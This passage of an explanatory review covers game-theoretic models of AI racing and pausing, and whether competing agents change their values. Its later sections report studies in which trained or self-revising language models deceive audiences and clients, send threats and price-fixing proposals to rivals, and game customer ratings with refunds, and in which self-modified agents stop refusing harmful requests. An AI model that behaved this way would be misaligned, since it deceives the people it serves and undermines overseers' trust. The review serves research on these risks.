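In the top row, the company's departure would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 36%, which is a lot to expect from one company leaving. In the bottom row, an increase of about six percentage points is enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless under racing conditions therefore have good reason to favour stopping, while people who think a careful winner would probably succeed have good reason to oppose it. The calculation omits the time that the company's own progress uses up, and including it would strengthen the case for stopping in both rows. Gan estimates that near-total restraint by one lab produces about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, but this cannot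 show whether the company should stop, because he treats all labs as equally careful.

A company could also stop for a limited time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone. Irving thinks Alexander's argument fails against this version. He also says that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than getting them to pause unconditionally. A conditional promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do.

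In the worked example, an agent that holds to 2 changes a year while its rival continues at 5 loses 4.5 points a year, so it would lose 0.45 points in such a trial if the trial lasted a tenth of a year. If the rival then slows down too, each of them gains 4.5 points a year. Counting gains over one further year, the trial is worth making if the rival is more than 10% likely to follow. For AI companies, the rival would have to be more likely than that to follow, because a company that stops for five weeks may keep falling further behind for months afterwards, as its rival's AI continues to speed up the rival's research.

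## Can rivals hold back without anyone to enforce it?

Irving's temporary pause works only if a rival chooses to follow. A rival could have either of two selfish reasons to do so. Racing past a slower competitor might be so dangerous that even the winner would be better off holding back too, which would make the race a stag hunt. Or racing ahead might benefit the rival at first but leave it worse off overall, once the other side finds out and speeds up too.

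### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each want to be first to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c to the shared hazard. The countries are equally likely to come first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first is x, which is less than half.

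A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. The table gives one country's payoffs at two levels of shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | 74 | 54 |
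| Both careful (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 30 |
| Careful alone (S) | 26 | 6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In both columns, a country does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates. It would suffer the shared harm even if it held back, because in this model one reckless country causes as much danger as two. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that slows down alone removes part of the danger.

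*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, expresses the change of game as a probability of disaster. Its author counts a joint pause as 0, a safe victory as a gain of W and a disaster as a loss of D. If disaster has probability p, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is better than a joint pause only if p is below

W/(W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of disaster reaches 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if the disaster is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, which depends only on how racing alone compares with pausing together, and an agent loses in neither case.

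The dispute is therefore partly about values. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might believe powerful AI would let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large. The author replied that few government decision-makers think about life extension, though heads of AI companies might.

Both sides also have to put the probability of disaster above the threshold. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one country puts its probability at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The second country does better to race whatever the first does. If the first country knows this, it will race too, despite its fears, so one confident competitor can prevent cooperation in what would otherwise be a stag hunt.

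### How much trust is enough?

Crossing the threshold makes joint restraint possible, but restraint may still require a lot of trust. Suppose losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is nine times as bad. If the probability of disaster is 11%, a country should pause only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will pause. If the probability is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. But if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at 20% rises to 62%.

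According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of a disaster at 10% or more. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is exactly 10%. At that probability, someone should pause only if they are certain that their rival will too.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. A state would have reason to race only if it expected superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But that advantage would also make the race dangerous for the state in the lead. A nuclear-armed rival might attack its data centres before it could finish building the AI. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every other military would be hard to control. Whoever did control it could also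 overpower the state's own democratic institutions.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. This supports their claim that states could cooperate even if they couldn't fully verify each other's compliance.

Another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't show how good verification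 has to be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in two steps:

| | Racing alone | Joint restraint | Joint race | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

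The first revision reflects dangers such as nuclear war and AI takeover. The second reflects how hard it would be to turn a lead into dominance, since rivals could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres.

By the last row, racing alone is no better than joint restraint, but a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, and it gets 3 either way if the rival holds back. Restraint therefore needs some further advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and agreements with penalties could help too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

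### When one side is ahead

These examples treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also considers a leader and a laggard. Each state either pauses to make its AI completely safe or races for a better chance of winning. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both states.

Their formulas show how bad a disaster must be before each state would pause. Suppose the loser of a safe race gets nothing and small differences in capability matter a lot. If the states are evenly matched, there are three possibilities, depending on the cost of a disaster relative to the value of a safe win:

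- Below about 1.6 times that value, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy. The leader will pause, whatever the laggard does, if a disaster would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard will still race against a pausing leader until this ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's pause, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the laggard knows that the leader would pause anyway. A clear lead can therefore make restraint more secure, but only if the laggard fears a disaster enough.

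Pausing is unrealistically attractive in this model. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence, and neither loses anything by waiting. A state that wanted new medicines sooner, for example, would pause only if it thought a disaster would be worse than it is in the model.

Whether rivals hold back depends on how much harm governments believe a disaster would cause, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes, but conclude that competition still dominates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

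The payoffs determine the type of game in much the same way across the models, but the models differ in their assumptions about how likely and how bad a disaster is, and how much a winner would gain. A government that thinks disaster is very unlikely is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that takes the risk seriously may be in a stag hunt against the same rival.

### When rivals can respond to a breach

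Players can hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly. In the worked example of two agents choosing between speeds of 2 and 5, T was 4.5, R was 0 and P was −4.5. Suppose each agent follows a strategy called a grim trigger, in which it keeps to 2 until it discovers that the other has sped up, and then races forever.

Two things determine whether the threat works. One is the discount factor d, which is how much a point in the next period is worth compared with a point now. The other is the detection lag k, the number of periods between a breach and its discovery. An agent that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on, while an honest agent gets R throughout. The first k periods carry a fraction 1 − dᵏ of the total weight, and all later periods carry the remaining dᵏ. Cheating therefore does not pay if

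R ≥ (1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏP

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the example, the right-hand side is 4.5/9, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d⁶ is about 0.53 and d⁷ about 0.48, so restraint is sustainable with a detection lag of six periods but not seven. More patient agents can tolerate longer lags, up to 68 periods if d is 0.99.

An agent may discount the future because it is impatient, or because it expects the game to end soon. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by racing in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, or in any earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this problem, but only if the agents don't expect it too soon.

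Abraham and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that the game ends when someone builds AGI. With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 10, a single round of their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 3 points if both are careful, 2 if both accelerate and 5 if it accelerates alone. Suppose also that each country uses a grim trigger and discovers a breach after one round.

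If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, permanent restraint is worth 19 points more to each country than a permanent race. Breaking the agreement is worth only about 5 points more than a permanent race, so neither country has a reason to break it. If the chance is 50%, restraint is worth 11 points more than a permanent race and breaking the agreement is worth 13.5 more, so each country does better by breaking it. Two rivals could therefore hold back for years and then start racing when one of them thinks AGI is near.

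Another problem with the grim trigger is that if one agent wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, both race forever. A milder response would limit the damage from such mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the repeated example, an agent that cheats loses its lead as soon as its rival matches its speed, but an AI company would keep what it had learned. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in their September 2026 model, where two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

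There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard may jump as the leader crosses the threshold, and it may keep rising as the leader moves further above it. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

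Each firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms with equal capability race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to catch up while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which may be to wait.

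Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If they race, profits grow at α − β for as long as the firms survive. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but exposes both firms to disaster. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

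effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, this is 0.1 a year. Racing then adds ten percentage points to annual profit growth, and it isn't worth it if the effective hazard is above 0.1 a year.

This condition shows which path the firms would choose together. It doesn't guarantee that they will take it, because each firm also has to consider what it can achieve alone. Consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed g at the threshold, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, and the rival's progress continues to hurt it as much as before. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, it gives up 0.25 a year. The two cutoffs create three regions:

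| Effective hazard a year | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Can the firms pace forever from a tie at the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not on past actions. In the middle region, both firms would rather pace together, but if one always races, the other does best to race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then has to race anyway. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout. If the rival had stopped at the threshold after catching up, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

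Pacing can hold in the middle region even if the firms keep no memory of past breaches. A firm that breaks away faces the danger of a race without gaining a useful lead, because its rival immediately races close behind. The firms could also use a grim trigger, which is a threat to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

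### When safety has fallen too far behind

Even firms that follow the pacing strategy race if they are too far above the threshold. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.2 a year whenever firms are above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year. With the other numbers unchanged, two firms with equal capability will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it takes longer, they race, because waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth. An agreement that would work today could therefore become impossible if the firms first raced for a few more years.

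Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it lets firms grow faster while staying safe, so they gain less by leaving the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard above the threshold stays constant, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing harder.

This result depends on firms knowing where the threshold is, but companies disagree about how capable an AI can be before it becomes too dangerous. One company might consider an AI safe that its rival thinks has crossed the threshold. In the model, the threshold also rises at the same speed however much the firms spend on safety, and there is no third firm that could overtake two that are pacing.

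### Hidden models

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore analyse a version in which a rival sees each advance only after a fixed lag L. A firm can then race in secret for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can stop the lead from growing by racing at full speed but can't close it, so the firm keeps the extra profits until a disaster happens. In the simple repeated game, by contrast, a longer lag only lets a cheat collect the temptation payoff for longer.

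The tolerable lag depends on the hazard. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same numbers as before, with a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 0.3 a year.

| Hazard a year above the threshold | Longest lag at which joint pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Joint pacing never holds |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 1.8 years |
| 0.2 | About 4.6 years |
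| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Firms that think a race would be only slightly worse than pacing therefore need to see each other's progress quickly. Firms that are more afraid of a disaster can tolerate more secrecy. Firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company. But joint racing remains an equilibrium however quickly firms see each other's progress, so transparency makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

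The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because in it a hidden AI system produces neither profits nor risk until its release. A real company can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, which would make a secret lead grow faster, and the system could cause harm inside the company or escape from it.

### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a repeated race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each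 round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine.

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

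The maximum risk changes the game considerably. The table gives one player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10% group, both players did slightly better by racing together than by both staying safe, so a race was not a coordination failure. In the 60% and 90% groups, the payoffs from always racing or always staying safe formed a stag hunt. But players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. Against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and it raised expected earnings from 59 to about 103 in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. Restraint was therefore fragile unless players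 responded to each other's choices.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

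The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the discussion and the regression estimates both support this one. Unsafe choices were common in all three groups.

The clearest pattern came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival chose Safe would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after a rival chose Unsafe. We would expect this if people reciprocate their rivals' choices. But the link was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which accounted for some pairs being more inclined to take risks throughout. Some of the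 apparent copying may reflect those differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

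Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among these is for both players to start Safe and then copy. At 60%, starting Unsafe is an equilibrium. Real players were not noticeably safer at 90% than at 60%, so the existence of a safe equilibrium did not mean that people found it.

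Unlike in an AI race, a player's Unsafe choices in the experiment could never cause a setback for the rival. The experiment therefore lacked the shared hazard that is the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The researchers also warn that the link between one player's choice and the next player's response may not be causal, since both depend on earlier play. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. No group played under a common rule, so the experiment did not test whether players would have preferred one.

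## Would an agent change its own values in order to win?

In the races described so far, agents chose how fast to change but not their goals. An agent that can edit itself, or design the successor that will act for it, can choose its goals too. Agents usually have reason to keep their goals, because an agent with new goals would stop serving the old ones. But if a rival can see an agent's goals and plan around them, the agent may better achieve its current goals by adopting different ones.

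### A manager who cares too much about sales

Economists have worked out a simple case. In a 1985 model by John Vickers, a firm's owner rewards the manager for sales as well as profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analysed the contracts that competing owners would choose. Like a redesigned AI agent, a manager in these models acts on goals that someone else chose.

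Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price falls as their total output rises, so if they make q₁ and q₂ units, each unit brings a profit of 10 − q₁ − q₂. The owners care only about profit. If their managers do too, the first firm's manager does best by making (10 − q₂)/2 units, and the second's by making (10 − q₁)/2. Each firm then makes 3.33 units and earns 11.1.

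Now suppose the first owner appoints a manager who values each unit sold at s₁ more than the profit it brings. This manager makes (10 + s₁ − q₂)/2 units. If the second manager has a similar bonus, s₂, then q₁ works out at (10 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3, and the first firm's profit is

(10 − s₁ − s₂)(10 + 2s₁ − s₂)/9

The bonus costs the owner nothing extra, because the owner can cut the manager's basic pay to match. Against a manager who cares only about profit, the best bonus is 2.5. If both owners offer bonuses, each settles on 2.

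| | Bonuses | Units made | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers seek profit | 0 and 0 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| Only the first manager also values sales | 2.5 and 0 | 5 and 2.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| Both managers also value sales | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |

The first owner gains from switching alone because the second manager, knowing that the first will produce a lot regardless, does best to cut output from 3.33 to 2.5. But the second owner can do the same. Against a rival with a bonus of 2, an owner earns 8 by matching it and only 7.1 by keeping a manager who seeks only profit. Both therefore switch, although a rule against such contracts would give each of them 11.1. Customers would oppose the rule, since the lower price when both switch is worth about 9.8 to them, more than the 6.2 that the two firms lose between them.

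Competition can also push agents toward less aggressive values. Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that sell slightly different products and compete on price, and found that each owner wants a manager who values an extra sale less than a profit-seeker would. Suppose each firm's sales are 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Profit-seeking managers charge 6.67, and each firm earns 44.4. If each owner instead charges the manager 0.91 for every unit sold, the managers raise their prices to 7.27, which hurts customers but increases each firm's profit to 46.3.

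Real companies do not clearly follow the model. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a version of it on executives' pay and did not confirm its predictions. The effects of sales and profits on pay varied a good deal between firms and industries. This is weak evidence about what an AI developer would do, because owners have many other reasons for how they pay managers. Still, the model shows only that owners can gain by changing goals, which doesn't mean they will change them.

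### Why the rival has to know

An owner who can't reveal the manager's new contract to the rival is better off not changing it, because the rival has no reason to cut its output. Suppose the first owner secretly appoints the manager with a bonus of 2.5, while the rival expects a normal manager and makes 3.33 units. The new manager makes 4.58 units, the price falls, and the firm earns 9.5 instead of the 11.1 it would have earned with a normal manager.

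The firm would earn even more by only pretending to change its manager's goals. A rival that wrongly believed the manager loved sales would make 2.5 units. A manager who secretly cared only about profit would then make 3.75 and earn the firm 14.1, compared with 12.5 from a real change. Every firm would therefore like to announce a change of goals without making one, so a rival should believe the announcement only if it comes with proof and the owner can't secretly change the contract back.

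AI systems might find such proof easier or harder to give than firms do. An agent whose goals were written in readable code could show that code to its rivals, if they could check that it was the code the agent ran. Today's models have no readable goals of this kind. A rival could still learn a lot by watching how the agent behaves, but an agent that wanted to bluff would know it was being watched and could act accordingly.

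People can also commit themselves by handing a decision to software. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural experiments in which delegation seems to work this way. Participants choose an agent beforehand and cannot change course once the game starts, so they respond less emotionally to what others do. Such commitment can help everyone, because it can hold people to cooperation as well as to aggression.

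### Binding oneself before thinking

The order in which agents commit can matter as much as what they commit to. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents in this position may hurry to bind themselves before they have thought properly, with disastrous results. He was concerned with agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone else's earlier malice caused their bad options. When such an agent learns that a rival has thrown away the wheel, it swerves, because crashing would be worse. But a rival that can predict this has a strong reason to throw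 the wheel away first. The agent may therefore do better to commit without finding out what its rival has done, or even without thinking about what the rival will do.

Suppose winning is worth 1, backing down alone is worth −1, a compromise is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. An agent that thinks first will back down if its rival is already bound, and two agents that both think first will compromise. If the rival commits blindly with probability p, committing blindly yields

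(1 − p) − 10p

while thinking first yields −p. Blind commitment is better if p is below 10%. When both agents behave in the same way, each therefore commits blindly 10% of the time. They crash in 1% of their encounters, and each averages −0.1 instead of the 0 it would get under a rule requiring both to think first. If a crash costs only 3, each commits blindly a third of the time, they crash in 11% of encounters, and their average falls to −0.33. A milder disaster leaves them worse off because it deters them less.

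An agent can commit itself without changing its values. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve but still wants to live. An agent that can't commit this way might instead make itself care more about winning than about surviving. People can rarely change their values at will, though a reputation for a violent temper has some of the same effect. Software that edits itself could change its values quickly and often.

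One reply is that agents clever enough to edit themselves would also be clever enough to avoid the trap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post, argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might help when both sides have already made slightly conflicting commitments, by keeping the conflict from turning into a disaster. An agent might also make its first commitments before it is wise enough to see the problem.

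Another reply is that agents should choose rules that do not reward bullying. An agent could give its rival the best outcome only if the rival visibly follows a policy that is good for both. A rival that understood this would gain nothing by binding itself to an aggressive policy. But each agent has to think about the other's rule before settling on its own, which an agent in a commitment race is afraid to do. As in a stag hunt, the fear disappears if each is confident that the other will cooperate.

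Agents could also agree on a waiting period. Each would announce its commitment, wait, and then confirm or withdraw it after seeing the others' commitments. Two drivers who had both promised never to swerve would then have a chance to notice the conflict. But agents might race to make the last announcement or to bind themselves outside the agreed procedure, so the waiting period would need rules too.

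### Training models to win customers

The owners and drivers in these models change on purpose. Most of the relevant experiments on AI test for a less deliberate change, in which systems that learn to succeed start to behave worse. To show that a system's values had changed, researchers would need evidence that the new behaviour persists where it brings no advantage. They would need to compare it with similar systems that learned without rivals to show that competition was the cause.

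El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

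Training usually made the models more persuasive. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, though its sales pitches won only 50.5% of the time. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time in the simulation, and people also preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou then used another model to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 products, 1,024 candidates and 1,024 articles that were not used in training. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after text feedback.

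| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

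Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's disinformation fell in the same setting. Some of the other increases are very small, such as Qwen's rise in misrepresentation, which is about 4 extra pitches in 1,024. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote gain comes from Llama and the disinformation increase comes from Qwen, which was trained by a different method.

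The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of by life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% of their original rates, respectively. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. What a model learns from competing therefore depends on its audience.

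This experiment shows a lasting change in behaviour, since training altered the models themselves and the effect appeared on new products and candidates. It does not show that the models came to value deception. They still had an audience to win over, so the experiment could not show whether they would also deceive when they had nothing to gain. It also does not isolate the effect of competition, because it compares the trained models with untrained ones. A model trained to please an audience without a competing message might exaggerate just as much. El and Zou's training resembles the owner's choice of manager, since a company could select a model for its sales and get a less honest one. But the company would gain directly from persuaded customers, whether or not rivals knew about the change.

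### Agents that rewrite their own sales strategy

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents made the changes themselves. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents told it. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and revised its written strategy. Its underlying model and the abilities it could offer stayed the same. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the agents' statements with the facts.

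Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the instructions did not mention deception, one round of rewriting raised their average win rate from 6% to 37%. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of an agent's turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. GPT-5 improved the most, going from winning 6% of bids to winning 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%.

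The agents' notes suggest that many of these falsehoods were deliberate. After rewriting its strategy without any guidance about honesty, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns. Strategies written to encourage deception also worked in new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen learned theirs in one scenario and then won every contract in nine others, while Qwen won 67% of contracts with a strategy written to encourage honesty.

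But the "honest" agents in this experiment were only relatively honest. With honest guidance, Gemini won every bid and used deception in fewer turns, about 40%. Yet Gemini and Kimi each made more than five separate deceptive claims a session, compared with fewer than four without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. Because they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, the increase also suggests that the guidance did not make these agents honest.

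In the experiment, competing agents rewrote their own strategies, and the new strategies were more deceptive. This is weaker evidence that rivalry changed what the agents wanted. Most of them had deceived the client before they rewrote anything, and there was no comparison group that revised its strategies without a competitor. The agents were also under instructions to win the contract the whole time, so they may have become more deceptive because they found better ways to pursue the same goal.

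Models also deceive their competitors without being rewritten or trained to win. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 leading models that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention deception or collusion. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Agents that had received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, and those short of stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending one. More successful models were not more likely to send such emails.

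These links are correlations, and Li and colleagues do not claim that one email caused the next. They also couldn't measure how honest the same models' emails would have been without rivals. Before-and-after comparisons matter because an agent that lies to a competitor may already have been willing to lie, so the lie alone does not show that competition has changed it.

### Safety can slip without a rival

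Agents that improve themselves can become less safe even without a competitor, as did the coding agent described earlier, which became more compliant after saving its strategies. Shao and colleagues found similar losses in other kinds of self-modification. In one case, they used a program to reorganise the steps a group of agents followed to write code. With the arrangement that worked best for ordinary programming, the agents refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. This seemingly harmless arrangement produced three answers and chose among them, but it favoured detailed answers, which were sometimes the most harmful.

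They also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between the 50th and 60th conversations and received a high rating. It then began to use refunds to earn good ratings and became much less safe. When the coding agent was reminded that its saved memories were for reference only, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, a little over a quarter of the way back to its original level. Since a single sentence undid part of the change, the agent seems to have been relying too heavily on its memories rather than acting on different underlying aims.

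*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that write down reusable skills. Writing down skills raised performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17. These agents had met malicious tasks while they were learning, so the results are weak evidence about agents that practice only on ordinary tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that studies have found declines in safety with every kind of self-modification it examined, including changes to models, memories, tools and procedures. It is still unknown whether an agent can keep a safety property through many rounds of change without human input.

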